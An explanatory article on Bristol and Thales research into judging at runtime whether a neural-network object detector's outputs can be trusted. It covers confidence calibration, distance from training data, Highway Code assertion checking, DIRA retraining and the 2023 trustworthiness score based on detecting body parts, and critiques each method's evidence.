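# Judging when neural-network perception can be trusted: work at Bristol's Trustworthy Systems Laboratory

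## Why a detector's own confidence is not enough

The Trustworthy Systems Laboratory is a computer science research group at the University of Bristol that studies how engineers can show that a computing system is reliable. Some of its work concerns machines that act on camera images, such as driverless vehicles and robots. These machines use a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer) to identify objects such as people and buses in each image. The network is sometimes wrong, and the correct answer isn't available while the machine is running. The group has worked with the engineering company Thales UK to develop ways of judging during operation whether to believe the network. The best known is the trustworthiness score of 2023, which accepts a detected person only if parts such as a face, a palm or legs are also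 detected.

Kerstin Eder, a professor of computer science, heads the laboratory. Eder's field is verification, which means checking that a design does what its specification requires. According to the University of Bristol, this covers both mathematical proof and testing in simulation. The university says the laboratory seeks confidence in a system in several ways, including simple design, transparency about how the system decides, and rigorous verification. For machine learning, the group hopes to combine transparency and verification by using explanations of a network's output to make an otherwise opaque program checkable.

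Abanoub Ghobrial, first author on the 2023 paper, trained as a mechanical engineer and began a computer science PhD at Bristol in March 2020. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, and Thales UK funded the PhD, which Thales co-supervised. In UKRI's *Delving into AI for autonomous systems*, Ghobrial describes its main subject as continual learning, which means retraining a network on new data without wiping out what it learned before. Bristol awarded the doctorate in June 2024. Two co-authors, Darryl Hond and Hamid Asgari, work at Thales's research centre in Reading and had already worked on the problem. *Quantifying Dataset Properties for Systematic Artificial Neural Network Classifier Verification* (White, Hond and Asgari, 2020) examined how a dataset's properties matter when checking a network. Thales and the university also ran a larger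 EPSRC-funded partnership from October 2017 to March 2023 on systems that combine people and autonomous machines, with uses in rail, maritime missions, surveillance and drone traffic.

### From an image to a list of boxes

An image classifier gives one label for a whole picture. Object detection is harder, since a street scene may contain no people or thirty. An object detector outputs a list in which each entry has a label (such as "person"), a rectangle around the object's predicted location in the image, and a number called the model confidence, usually between 0 and 1.

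The network whose output is under judgement is the main detector. Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, used YOLOv5, a member of a popular family of fast detectors, which its developers had already trained on COCO, a collection of 328,000 everyday photographs with human-drawn labels. (DNN stands for deep neural network.)

A detector can output many more boxes than there are objects, many of them with very low confidence, so the designer sets a threshold. The system acts on boxes at or above the threshold and ignores the rest. Suppose an image yields three "person" boxes with confidences 0.91, 0.62 and 0.34, and the threshold is 0.5. The vehicle slows for two people. If the third box is a child half hidden by a parked car, the detector detected something, but the system ignored it because the confidence was below the threshold.

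There is no neutral value for that threshold. Ghobrial and colleagues say the choice depends on the application, its performance requirements and its regulators, and in their own experiments they tested thresholds from 0 to 100 per cent.

### Counting the right and wrong boxes

Evaluating a detector requires ground truth, a record of what was really in the images, which normally comes from people who draw and label boxes by hand. A detector's box rarely matches a human's box exactly, so evaluators need a rule for when the two agree. The usual measure is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, and a common rule counts a detection as correct if the label matches and this ratio exceeds 0.50. This threshold is fairly lenient, since two boxes of the same size have a ratio of exactly 0.50 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

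With a matching rule in place, there are three things to count:

- A true positive is a box that matches a real object.
- A false positive is a box with no such object behind it.
- A false negative is a real object that got no accepted box.

(There is no useful count of true negatives. As Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, asks, how many non-objects does an empty image contain?)

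Take a set of images with 12 people in it. The detector gives 10 "person" boxes, of which 8 are correct and 2 are false, and it misses 4 people. Precision is the share of boxes that are right, and recall is the share of people found:

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}=\frac{8}{10}=0.80\qquad \text{Recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}=\frac{8}{12}\approx 0.67$$

The F1 score combines the two in a way that punishes a detector for being poor at either:

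$$F1=\frac{2\cdot \text{Precision}\cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall}}\approx 0.73$$

If raising the threshold removes both false boxes but also two of the correct ones, precision rises to 1.00, while recall drops to 6 out of 12 and F1 falls to 0.67. The detector now misses half the people in the images, yet anyone who looked only at precision would call it an improvement. This is why the Bristol researchers, who mainly wanted better precision, also tracked F1.

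Human labels are also incomplete. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators recheck four widely used datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. They found 40 per cent more objects in the COCO images they checked and 60 per cent more in KITTI, a set of driving scenes. Part of the increase comes from differing conventions about what to label, and much of it consists of small, hidden or tightly packed objects. When they counted only larger objects on which annotators strongly agreed, the number of missing labels in COCO fell from 16,219 to 2,685. The ranking of detectors also barely changed. However, detecting a real but unlabelled person counts as a false positive, so absolute precision figures on COCO, one of the two datasets in the Bristol tests, may be somewhat too low.

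### What confidence can and cannot tell

This scoring happens before deployment, and on the road there are no human-drawn boxes to compare with. Software testers call the general difficulty the oracle problem, meaning that checking an answer requires an independent source for the right one. The system does have the model's confidence in each box, so the obvious approach is to trust the boxes with high confidence. Ghobrial and colleagues used this approach as the baseline to beat.

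How good a baseline is it? That depends partly on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Lane's example is ten predictions that each have confidence 0.7. If seven are right, the model is perfectly calibrated on them. To measure calibration over a whole test set, researchers commonly sort the detections into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$ECE=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

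Here $N$ is the number of detections, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the fraction of those that are correct, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured this for five detectors in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*. They trained the detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes, then tested them, without retraining, on other clear scenes and on fog, rain, snow and night. Night scenes, for example, are out-of-distribution inputs for these detectors, meaning that they are unlike the training data. The calibration errors below cover cars, buses, trucks and people together, and the recall figures cover only people.

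| Detector | Calibration error, clear day | Calibration error, night | Recall for people, clear day | Recall for people, night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

For the last two detectors, which have different designs from the YOLO family, confidence is a poor guide even in good weather and a worse one at night. The formula doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. But DETR's precision at night was 0.35 or less for every class, so underconfidence alone can't explain an error of 0.58, assuming both figures cover the same boxes. A good part of the error must be overconfidence, which is more dangerous than underconfidence.

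In the YOLO rows, calibration error stays around 0.01 to 0.02 in all conditions, which seems to favor the baseline. This matters here because Bristol's main detector is also a YOLO model, though an older version that Mahin and colleagues did not test. However, low calibration error alone is not enough for a designer to rely on a YOLO model's confidence scores.

I don't think the figures can carry that much weight, and Lane supplies two of the reasons.

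First, many detections have confidence near zero, and they outweigh the rest in the average calibration error. Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes. Fifty have confidence 0.9, but only 35 of them are right, and the other 50 have confidence 0.3, of which 15 are right. The calibration error is 0.10, all of it from overconfidence in the 0.9 boxes, which are the ones the system would act on. Adding 900 boxes with confidence 0.01, nine of them right, lowers the error to 0.01, even though the detector is just as overconfident in the 0.9 boxes.

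Lane's other reason is that a detector gives no confidence score for an object it misses, so the scores of accepted boxes can't reveal the misses. In the table, YOLO11m's calibration error fell slightly between clear day and night, and its precision for people barely changed (0.75 to 0.74), but its recall for people fell from 0.55 to 0.36. At night it missed nearly two thirds of the people, although the boxes it did produce were about as reliable as before. The clear and night images come from different datasets, so darkness may not explain the whole drop.

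Broader research on calibration has produced mixed results. Lane cites work that attributes overconfidence far from the training data to a common building block of neural networks, and other work that finds some recent image classifiers among the best calibrated. For detectors, the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) concludes that changed conditions often make them overconfident or underconfident, by amounts that vary with the class or size of object.

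Engineers can recalibrate a detector's confidence scores after training, but the standard techniques need labelled examples from the conditions in which the system will run, and those labels are missing. Recalibration also does not change the detections themselves. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes by Kuzucu and colleagues, in which recalibration made the confidence scores more accurate but fog still degraded how well the detector located objects. The same paper points out that a confidence threshold tuned on familiar data does not guarantee a particular miss rate in unfamiliar conditions.

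Even when a detector is perfectly calibrated, its confidence only gives the error rate across a group of boxes. Among many boxes with confidence 0.8, one in five is wrong, but the score doesn't distinguish the wrong boxes from the correct ones. A system that must decide about a single box needs further evidence.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Ghobrial and colleagues object to confidence for a different reason, which is that it is opaque. The confidence score comes from the same black box as the prediction, so it offers no reasoning that a developer or regulator could inspect. A score that nobody can explain may still be right most of the time, but its opacity matters most when somebody must justify the system to others, as in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

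It depends on a distinction between trust and trustworthiness, which machine-learning papers often use interchangeably. Trust here means a person's subjective estimate of how likely someone or something is to behave as that person would like. It varies with experience, so a passenger may trust a driverless car more after a hundred uneventful journeys even though the car hasn't changed. Trustworthiness rests on characteristics that the system can be shown to have and that count as evidence of correct behaviour against some reference. According to the laboratory's home page, trust comes and goes, "but trustworthiness should be demonstrable."

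Ghobrial and colleagues apply this distinction to an earlier method, the trust score of Jiang and colleagues. That method compares a classifier's answer with the answer suggested by the most similar training examples, and treats agreement as a good sign. It therefore has a reference, and engineers don't have to decide which features of an object matter. Ghobrial and colleagues still class it as a measure of trust, because the comparison does not depend on any characteristic that someone could point to in the prediction. A later version by De Bie and colleagues adds a visual explanation, but only after computing the score, whereas the Bristol researchers want the visible characteristics to produce the score.

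The distinction is partly a matter of definition, since similarity to known examples is also evidence. The Bristol version adds evidence that a person can check by eye, by looking for a palm inside the box. Experiments are needed to determine whether finding one makes the box more likely to be correct.

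## Monitoring inputs and behaviour, and retraining after errors, 2020 to 2024

By 2022 the Bristol and Thales researchers had a plan for how a system should respond to its own wrong predictions. *Trustworthy Adaptation of DNN Classifiers*, a poster from that year by Ghobrial, Asgari and Eder, shows the plan as a loop. A monitor collects data while the autonomous system operates and compares it with specifications and regulations. If the comparison shows that the network misclassified something, the system works out the correct label, retrains the network with it, installs the updated version and returns to monitoring.

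The poster includes two ways to detect the error. One, which Ghobrial and colleagues call direct detection, uses the trustworthiness score to examine the prediction itself. The other, assertion monitoring, is indirect. It checks how the vehicle behaves, and a broken driving rule suggests that something went wrong earlier, perhaps in perception. The poster has only a concept for correcting the label. The group also drew on an older kind of monitor, developed at Thales, which checks the images going into the network.

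### Distance from the training data

A system on the road has no labels for the images it receives, but it can compare them with the images used in training. In February 2020, White and colleagues introduced a measure of the difference between a training set and a test set, to put test results in context. A classifier that scores 95 per cent on near copies of its training images may do much worse in fog, so an accuracy figure means little unless engineers also know how much the test images differ from the training images.

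The Thales measure uses the network's neurons to calculate that distance. A neuron is a small unit that outputs a number, its activation, for each image. Comparing the pixels directly would work poorly, because two photographs of the same bus can differ in almost every pixel. The measure extends ideas from DeepGauge, a 2018 set of criteria for judging how thoroughly a test set exercises a network.

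In a simplified version of the method, engineers run all the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest activation of every neuron. If a neuron stays between 0.2 and 0.8 on the training images but reaches 1.1 on a foggy image from a new set, it is 0.3 outside its range. The average of these excesses over all neurons and all the new images is the new set's distance, which is zero if no neuron left its range. The Thales researchers developed several variants and also tried the maximum mean discrepancy, an established statistical measure of the difference between two sets of data.

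Engineers next assemble labelled test sets offline, at various distances from the training data, and plot the classifier's accuracy on each as a curve. Accuracy might be 96 per cent at distance 0.1, 90 per cent at 0.2 and 71 per cent at 0.3. In operation, the system computes the incoming images' distance from the training data, which needs no labels, and uses the curve to estimate accuracy. At distance 0.2, the estimate would be about one error in ten images.

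White and colleagues propose writing such a curve into a system's requirements. For example, the system could be required to reach at least 90 per cent accuracy on any test set at a distance of 0.2 or less. This is more informative than requiring 90 per cent accuracy alone, which a supplier could achieve by choosing easy test images.

But the forecast depends on the new images differing from the training data in much the same way as the offline test sets did. A harmless change in colour and a harmful loss of contrast might produce the same distance. An image can also be hard without being unusual, such as one of a child half hidden by a parked car on a clear day. And the curve gives an average over many images, so, like a well-calibrated confidence score, it doesn't identify which predictions are wrong.

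It is more useful for detecting that operating conditions have changed, which is when retraining becomes worth considering. The Bristol researchers cite the Thales measures as one way to detect such changes.

### Checking the driving instead

In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) turned rules from the UK Highway Code, the official guide for road users, into assertions. These are formal conditions that a computer can check automatically. Engineers verify computer chips in a similar way. A typical chip assertion requires the chip to acknowledge a request within a fixed number of clock cycles. A driving assertion might require a car to have had its indicator on for the five seconds before it enters a motorway exit lane.

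Translating the rules takes some work, because the Highway Code relies on its readers' common sense. Rule 163 tells drivers to "not get too close to the vehicle you intend to overtake", but doesn't say how close is too close. The researchers chose the stopping distance, and fitted a formula to the Highway Code's own table:

$$SD = 0.300v + (0.058 - 0.011v + 0.015v^2)$$

$v$ is the speed in miles per hour and $SD$ is in metres. The first term is the distance a car covers while a human driver reacts, and the bracket is the braking distance. At 25 mph these distances are 7.5 and 9.2 metres, or 16.7 in total. The researchers call the stretch of road of this length in front of a vehicle its danger space. The assertion requires that whenever the overtaking car is across the centre line, the vehicle it is passing is farther away than the stopping distance.

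Rule 162 is harder because it requires that "the road is sufficiently clear ahead", and how much road is sufficient depends on every vehicle's speed and on the driving style. A car that pulls out late, steers sharply and cuts back in close needs less road than one that leaves generous gaps. Harper and colleagues divided overtaking into pulling out, passing and cutting in, and derived a formula for the safe distance ahead, which is how far away an oncoming vehicle must be when the overtaking car starts to cross the centre line.

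They tested the assertion in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In each of three runs, a car followed the same path around a parked vehicle at 25 mph while another car approached at the same speed. Only the oncoming car's starting point changed between runs. They compared the distance in each run with the distance required for three driving styles.

| Run | Distance to oncoming car | Relaxed style | Nominal style | Aggressive style |
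| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 76.43 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Near miss | 58.33 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Collision | 35.63 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The simulated car drove in roughly the nominal style, and the verdicts for that style match what happened. The other columns matter because an outside checker may not have access to the vehicle's plans. A checker that assumes relaxed driving rejects an overtake that was safe, and one that assumes aggressive driving accepts an overtake in which the cars came within a metre of each other. The experiment had only three runs, so it demonstrates the method but can't give an error rate.

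Harper and colleagues had no roadworthy autonomous car, so they tested on real footage from a public video of a human driver's journey. The driver pulled out to overtake on a road that looked clear, but had to pull back in when an oncoming car appeared from behind a slight dip and bend. The researchers ran YOLOv3, an earlier member of the detector family they later used for the trustworthiness score, on each frame. They estimated distances from the width of the detector's bounding boxes, since a car twice as far away looks half as wide. The video didn't include speeds, so they assumed every vehicle was travelling at its speed limit.

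All the assertions passed while the car was pulling out. About six seconds into the manoeuvre, three failed at once because each car was inside the other's danger space and the two spaces overlapped. If the oncoming car had been visible from the start, the overlap assertion would have failed first. At the assumed 60 mph, the formula gives each car a danger space of about 71 metres, so by this estimate the oncoming car was already closer than that when the assertions failed. A single check at the start of the overtake would have missed the danger, which is why the researchers argue for checking continually.

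Although the danger remained, the assertions went back to "pass" for a few frames shortly after failing, because light rain had degraded the video and the oncoming car was still small in the image. The monitor depended on a neural network to locate the vehicles, and a car that the detector misses can't break any assertion. A monitor that gets its positions from the main detector will therefore tend to fail when that detector does. The researchers recommend better cameras and also suggest classifiers that adapt to harsh conditions.

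### From a broken rule to a wrong label

Suppose an autonomous car doesn't detect an oncoming van, starts to overtake, and breaks the assertion about safe distance. The violation alone doesn't show that perception was at fault, because bad planning, worn brakes or the other driver's speeding could also cause it. In the video, the road hid the oncoming car, so there was no perception error. Conversely, many perception errors never lead to a violation. If the network labels a cyclist as a pedestrian but the car leaves plenty of room, it breaks no rule and the wrong label goes unnoticed.

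This makes assertions better at catching errors that have consequences than at supplying examples for retraining. To retrain the network, a person or program must trace the violation to a particular image and identify what it contained.

Assertions also can't cover the whole Highway Code. Some of its advice is about what drivers should look at or consider, such as their mirrors before moving out. An outside observer can't check this from the vehicle's position and speed, so the vehicle would have to report its perceptions and decisions. Harper and colleagues left such rules for future work.

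### Retraining without losing the old skills

The usual way to teach a network about new conditions is to add new examples to the original training set and retrain on everything. Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues (2022) argue that this is cumbersome during operation, and that withdrawing systems from service for retraining becomes impractical as the number of systems grows. Training only on the new examples is quick, but if there are just a few, the network may fit them and lose much of its accuracy on everything else, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

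The researchers first posted the paper in 2022 as *Operational Adaptation of DNN Classifiers using Elastic Weight Consolidation*. A substantially revised version, *DIRA* (2024), short for Dynamic Incremental Regularised Adaptation, appeared at an IEEE conference in Singapore in June 2024, a week after Ghobrial received his doctorate. The University of Bristol's *Mr Abanoub Ghobrial* page gives his thesis title as *Operational Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks*, which is close to the paper's original title.

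Both versions use elastic weight consolidation, a method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ideally, retraining would minimise the error on the old and new data together, but the old data is no longer available. Elastic weight consolidation replaces the missing part with an approximation. When the original training ends, the weights are at a low point of the old error, where the slope is zero. For small changes, the old error therefore grows with the square of the change, at a rate that depends on how sharply the error curves upwards. This gives the quantity that DIRA minimises:

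$$E_{\text{new}}(w)+\lambda\sum_j F_j\,\bigl(w_j-w_j^{\text{old}}\bigr)^2$$

The first term is the error on the new samples. In the sum, $w_j$ is the current value of weight $j$ and $w_j^{\text{old}}$ is its value after the original training. $F_j$ is the Fisher information, which estimates how sharply the old error rises when that weight moves, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. (The update rule printed in the paper subtracts the penalty's gradient where it should add it, which would push the weights away from their old values.)

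If two weights have $F$ values of 10 and 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 1, changing the first by 0.2 adds 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 to the penalty, while changing the second by the same amount adds 0.004. Retraining therefore mostly changes weights like the second, which mattered little for the old images.

In DIRA the system carries a copy of the original network and the Fisher values, but none of the original training data. Each retraining starts from the original network, because the approximation holds only near that low point. So adjustments made for fog are lost when the system retrains for snow, unless it has kept the foggy samples and includes them in the retraining.

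### Ten rounds of noisy digits

The 2022 version tested the idea on handwritten digits. The researchers trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of clean images of the digits 0 to 9, and then exposed it to n-MNIST, which adds three types of noise. Each pairing of a digit and a noise type counted as a separate task, making 30 noisy tasks. They retrained the network ten times as new noisy digits arrived, and compared elastic weight consolidation with plain retraining under three limits on acceptable forgetting.

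Accuracy on the clean digits stayed close to its original level with the penalty, but collapsed for some digits without it. Plain retraining gave slightly better results on the noisy tasks used in training, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

Accuracy also fell on noisy digits that had not yet appeared. Ghobrial and colleagues weren't concerned, because these tasks lay outside the conditions the system was meant to handle. That makes sense for a machine with a settled routine, but it is less reassuring for a vehicle, which may soon meet new conditions. The retrained network would then start with lower accuracy than the original.

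Each round of retraining also took longer than the last, because the system kept every new example and retrained on all of them. The researchers suggested using the Thales dissimilarity measures to find and discard examples of situations that the system no longer encounters.

### Corrupted photographs

The later version used photographs instead of digits and replaced the ten rounds with a simpler test of how much accuracy improves after retraining on up to 100 labelled samples from a new condition. It used standard benchmarks that add 15 types of corruption, such as fog, snow, blur and loss of contrast, to ordinary test images. All the results below are for the most severe level of corruption.

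On CIFAR-10C, which has ten classes of small images, average accuracy rose from 59.6 to 74.5 per cent. Accuracy on low-contrast images rose from 19.2 to 60.2 per cent, but on images damaged by JPEG compression it fell from 79.8 to 79.5. On CIFAR-100C, which has a hundred classes, the average rose from 31.4 to 45.8 per cent. Ghobrial's article for UKRI reports improvements of about 25 per cent on average and around 40 per cent in some conditions. The first figure seems to be relative and the second absolute, since the average gain on CIFAR-10C is 15 percentage points, or 25 per cent of the starting accuracy, while the gain on low-contrast images is 41 percentage points.

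The researchers compared their method with others on ImageNet-C, a harder benchmark with a thousand classes, starting every method from the same network. Two of the other methods, NORM and DUA, adjust the averages that a network uses to rescale its activations, since a change such as fog can shift those averages. Test-time training (TTT) adjusts the early layers by training the network on a side task for which the system can generate the answers itself, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated.

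| Method | What it adjusts | Needs correct labels | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | Nothing | No | 13.8% |
| TTT | Early layers, through a side task | No | 16.4% |
| DUA | Rescaling averages, mixing old and new | No | 21.8% |
| NORM | Rescaling averages, from new images only | No | 22.7% |
| DIRA | Weights, subject to the penalty | Yes | 24.7% |

DIRA has the best average and ranks first on eight of the 15 corruptions. But its lead over NORM is only two percentage points, the table has no error ranges, and DIRA used correct labels for its samples, while the other methods did not. An adapted network that is right on a quarter of the images is still far from usable. However, 100 samples can cover at most a tenth of the classes, so most of the improvement must come from adjusting to the corruption in general.

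On CIFAR-10C the researchers also tried plain retraining, without the penalty. At a common learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), it never improved on the original network. At a much lower rate it did, and it caught up with DIRA as the number of samples grew. DIRA's advantage was clearest below ten samples. The ImageNet-C comparison used 100 samples and left out plain retraining, so it's quite possible that labels and a low learning rate, rather than the penalty, account for most of DIRA's lead there.

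The paper's claim to a state-of-the-art result is based on a comparison with methods from 2020 to 2022, which was already ageing when the conference took place. The starting network, ResNet-18, is a small design from 2016. Larger networks trained on many more images now start from much higher accuracy on this kind of corruption, before any adaptation. DIRA's figures are best read as a comparison between methods on one old network, not as a guide to what a current system could achieve.

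The need for labels is the bigger obstacle to using DIRA in the loop. Ghobrial presents the work in a UKRI article as a step towards systems that adapt "without the need for a human-in-the-loop", but in the experiments the correct labels came with the benchmark. On the road, a monitor might establish that the label "person" is wrong, but the network can't learn from that without the correct one. Ghobrial and colleagues suggest removing this need by combining DIRA with a self-supervised method such as TTT. They leave that to future work, along with how to renew the safety evidence for a network that has changed.

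## The trustworthiness score of 2023

The trustworthiness score (TS) is meant to identify which boxes are unreliable by assessing each prediction separately. Neither the Thales distance measures nor the driving assertions do this. Ghobrial and colleagues presented the score at an IEEE conference on AI testing in Athens in July 2023.

### Looking for parts inside the box

The method relies on the fact that a real person has parts that a camera can often see. Before deployment, engineers write feature specifications. Each states a part that an object of a given class shall show, such as "a person shall include a palm". While the system runs, a separate detector for each part searches the image. The monitor measures how far each part it finds overlaps with the main detector's "person" box, and adds up the results:

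$$TS=\sum_i \beta_i\,a_i\,R_i$$

$R_i$ is the overlap between part $i$ and the predicted box. $a_i$ is 1 if the overlap reaches a limit, which the researchers set at 70 per cent, and 0 if it doesn't. Engineers can use the weight $\beta_i$ to treat one part as stronger evidence than another, but the researchers left every weight at 1. The monitor accepts the box if the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 1.5, and a "person" box contains all of a face (1.0), most of a palm (0.8) and some of a pair of legs (0.6). The legs are below the overlap limit and are not counted, so TS is 1.8 and the monitor accepts the box. A second person is walking away from the camera, with neither face nor palm visible. Their legs overlap with the box by 0.9, so TS is 0.9 and the monitor rejects the box, even though it contains a person.

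This example treats $R$ as the fraction of the part's own rectangle that lies inside the person box. Ghobrial and colleagues call $R$ an area but don't say what they divide it by. If $R$ were measured in raw pixels, a face 100 pixels wide and high would contribute 10,000 and a face 10 pixels wide and high only 100, so a single threshold would favour people near the camera. If $R$ were a share of the person box, a face might cover 5 per cent and could never reach the 70 per cent limit. Of these readings, only the fraction of the part fits the limit, but anyone reproducing the method would have to guess.

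If that reading is right, TS is close to a count of the parts that pass the limit. Each one adds between 0.7 and 1.0, so one part gives at most 1.0, two give 1.4 to 2.0, and three give at least 2.1. A threshold of 1.2 therefore requires at least two parts to pass.

That simplicity helps anyone who has to inspect the system, since an engineer can look up which parts were missing from a rejected box. It also avoids the problem of writing formal specifications for the numbers inside a network, which *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes as still open. An engineer can specify a palm in words. However, the method needs a working detector for every part of every class, and some objects, such as a ball, have no distinctive parts.

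A forerunner of the idea, *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks* (2022), checks a detector against the rule "Heads and limbs belong to a person", so wherever there is an arm, there should be a person close by. A violation suggests that the detector missed a person, whereas a low TS suggests that it detected one who isn't there. The 2022 method also looks for signs of an arm in the detector's own activations, instead of running a second program.

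TS could not catch every false positive. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) sorts a detector's wrong boxes into five kinds: a wrong class, a wrong location, both at once, a duplicate of another box, and a box containing only background. A search for parts should help catch background boxes and wrong classes. But two boxes around the same person both contain the face, and a box that cuts a person off at the waist can contain a face and two palms. The evaluation counts these boxes as errors, but TS would tend to mark them as trustworthy. It would also mark a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus as trustworthy.

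### A second score for missed people

Rejecting false boxes does not help with people the system has missed, so the researchers added a suspiciousness score (SS) for the whole image. The score is the total area of the boxes that the system ignored because their confidence fell below the threshold. A large total suggests that the system may have ignored something real.

In the earlier example, the half-hidden child's box fell below the threshold. If that box covers 6,000 pixels and the alarm goes off at 5,000, the system gets a warning. If the child is twice as far away, the box covers about 1,500 pixels, and there is no alarm unless other ignored boxes make up the difference. A person for whom the detector outputs no box adds nothing to the sum.

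### The test with YOLOv5

Ghobrial and colleagues tested both scores on person detection, using the 902 images of the INRIA dataset and the far larger COCO dataset. They took a face detector from the open-source library Dlib and a palm detector from Google's MediaPipe toolkit. They trained their own leg detector on the lower halves of COCO's person bounding boxes.

They compared TS with the confidence baseline at each threshold. TS raised precision by about 40 per cent at low thresholds and made no difference at high ones, and they reported an average gain of 20 per cent. For SS, the corresponding figures were 10 per cent, zero and 5 per cent. In the abstract of an early version, *A Measure of Trustworthiness to Evaluate CNNs Predictions* (2023), they write that the method "consistently improves the precision of predictions", which is too strong because neither TS nor SS gave any gain at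 high thresholds.

This pattern is unsurprising because a low threshold lets in a lot of false boxes, many of which contain nothing like a face or a palm. At a threshold of 0.9, few false boxes are left to remove.

The size of the gains is less clear, because the researchers never specify whether they mean percentage points. If precision starts at 0.50, a gain of 40 points raises it to 0.90, while a relative gain of 40 per cent raises it to 0.70. Both averages are also exactly half of the largest gain, so they may be rough midpoints rather than averages over all the thresholds.

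TS did less well on F1, which also accounts for the people it misses. With only faces and palms, it did not beat the baseline, presumably because it rejected too many people who were facing away or had their hands out of view. It beat the baseline once the researchers added legs, so the most important result depends on the legs detector, the only part detector they built themselves.

### How much of the gain comes from the parts?

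Raising the confidence threshold can also increase precision, without any part detectors. Comparing the two methods at the same threshold is therefore misleading, because TS accepts fewer boxes than the baseline. For example, if 100 boxes pass a threshold of 0.3 and 80 are right, TS might keep 64 of the right boxes and 2 of the false ones, raising precision from 0.80 to 0.97. If raising the baseline's threshold to 0.6 also leaves 64 right and 2 false, the search for parts has added nothing. A fair test would compare the number of false boxes when both methods detect the same number of real people. Comparing F1 scores partly addresses this, but a better F1 at a threshold of 0.05 is of little use if nobody would run a detector at that threshold.

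The researchers also tuned TS in a way that favours it. At each confidence threshold, they chose the TS threshold that gave the best F1, and they don't mention using a separate set of images to choose it. If their search included a TS threshold of zero, which accepts everything, TS could not have done worse than the baseline on those images. There are so few meaningful thresholds to choose from that I expect the distortion to be small on COCO and larger on the 902 images of INRIA. COCO has a different problem because both YOLOv5 and the legs detector were trained on it. If the test included training images, the COCO results are weak evidence of how well TS works on new ones.

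The lower half of a person box often contains legs, but if the person is sitting at a table, it may contain a tablecloth. A legs detector trained on such examples may simply learn to recognise people, and TS would then partly measure agreement between two person detectors with the same training data. In the example above, the part detectors fired on 2 of the 20 false boxes. If a legs detector shared YOLOv5's mistakes and fired on 12 of the 20, precision would be 64 out of 76, or 0.84, hardly better than the original 0.80.

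There is some evidence that person detectors depend heavily on legs. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares how often pedestrian detectors miss people when particular joints are hidden. The difference in miss rate averaged 21.1 per cent for hips, knees and ankles, 12.2 per cent for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 per cent for the head. The detectors did not include YOLOv5, but if it behaves similarly, a person whose legs are behind a car is more likely to get a low confidence and also loses one of the three parts that could have offset it.

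A comparison with a second person detector that does not use body parts would settle this. Ghobrial and colleagues had no such baseline, but *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023), which appeared in the same month as the Athens conference, includes one. Its monitor compares person boxes with body-part boxes to predict both false detections and missed people, either for a whole image or for individual objects. The baseline replaces the part detector with an ordinary second detector, so any advantage over it must come from the parts.

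The paper acknowledges two limits, one of which is out-of-distribution inputs. The part detectors are also limited by their training data, so fog thick enough to confuse YOLOv5 may also keep MediaPipe from detecting a palm. TS would then reject real people just when the main detector was already finding fewer of them. For a vehicle, ignoring a person is usually worse than braking for a shadow, so it would be safer to treat a rejected box as a reason for caution than as an empty road.

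The other limit is that a single score can't capture every aspect of trustworthiness. A Bristol-affiliated survey by Chance (2023) groups the qualities of a trustworthy autonomous system under headings that include reliability, robustness, security, accountability and ethics. TS is relevant to reliability and robustness at most.

### Distance to known examples

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, defined the trust score that the Bristol researchers contrast with their own. After discarding outliers from each class of training examples, the score compares two distances for a new input $x$:

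$$\xi=\frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the predicted class}}$$

If a picture that the network calls a bus is at distance 2 from the nearest bus and distance 6 from the nearest example of anything else, the score is 3, which supports the prediction. If the nearest bus is at distance 5 and the nearest other example is a truck at distance 2, the score is 0.4, and the label is probably wrong. The distances can be computed from the raw input or from the activations in one of the network's layers.

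I find the Bristol objection, that this score measures only trust, less persuasive than the practical objection that it helps mainly on small, simple datasets. On small datasets with few measurements per example, Jiang and colleagues found that their score identified correct predictions better than the classifier's confidence did. On images the advantage mostly disappeared, and they describe the result on CIFAR-100 as essentially negative. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) cites later work that found the approach ineffective on large datasets and complex models.

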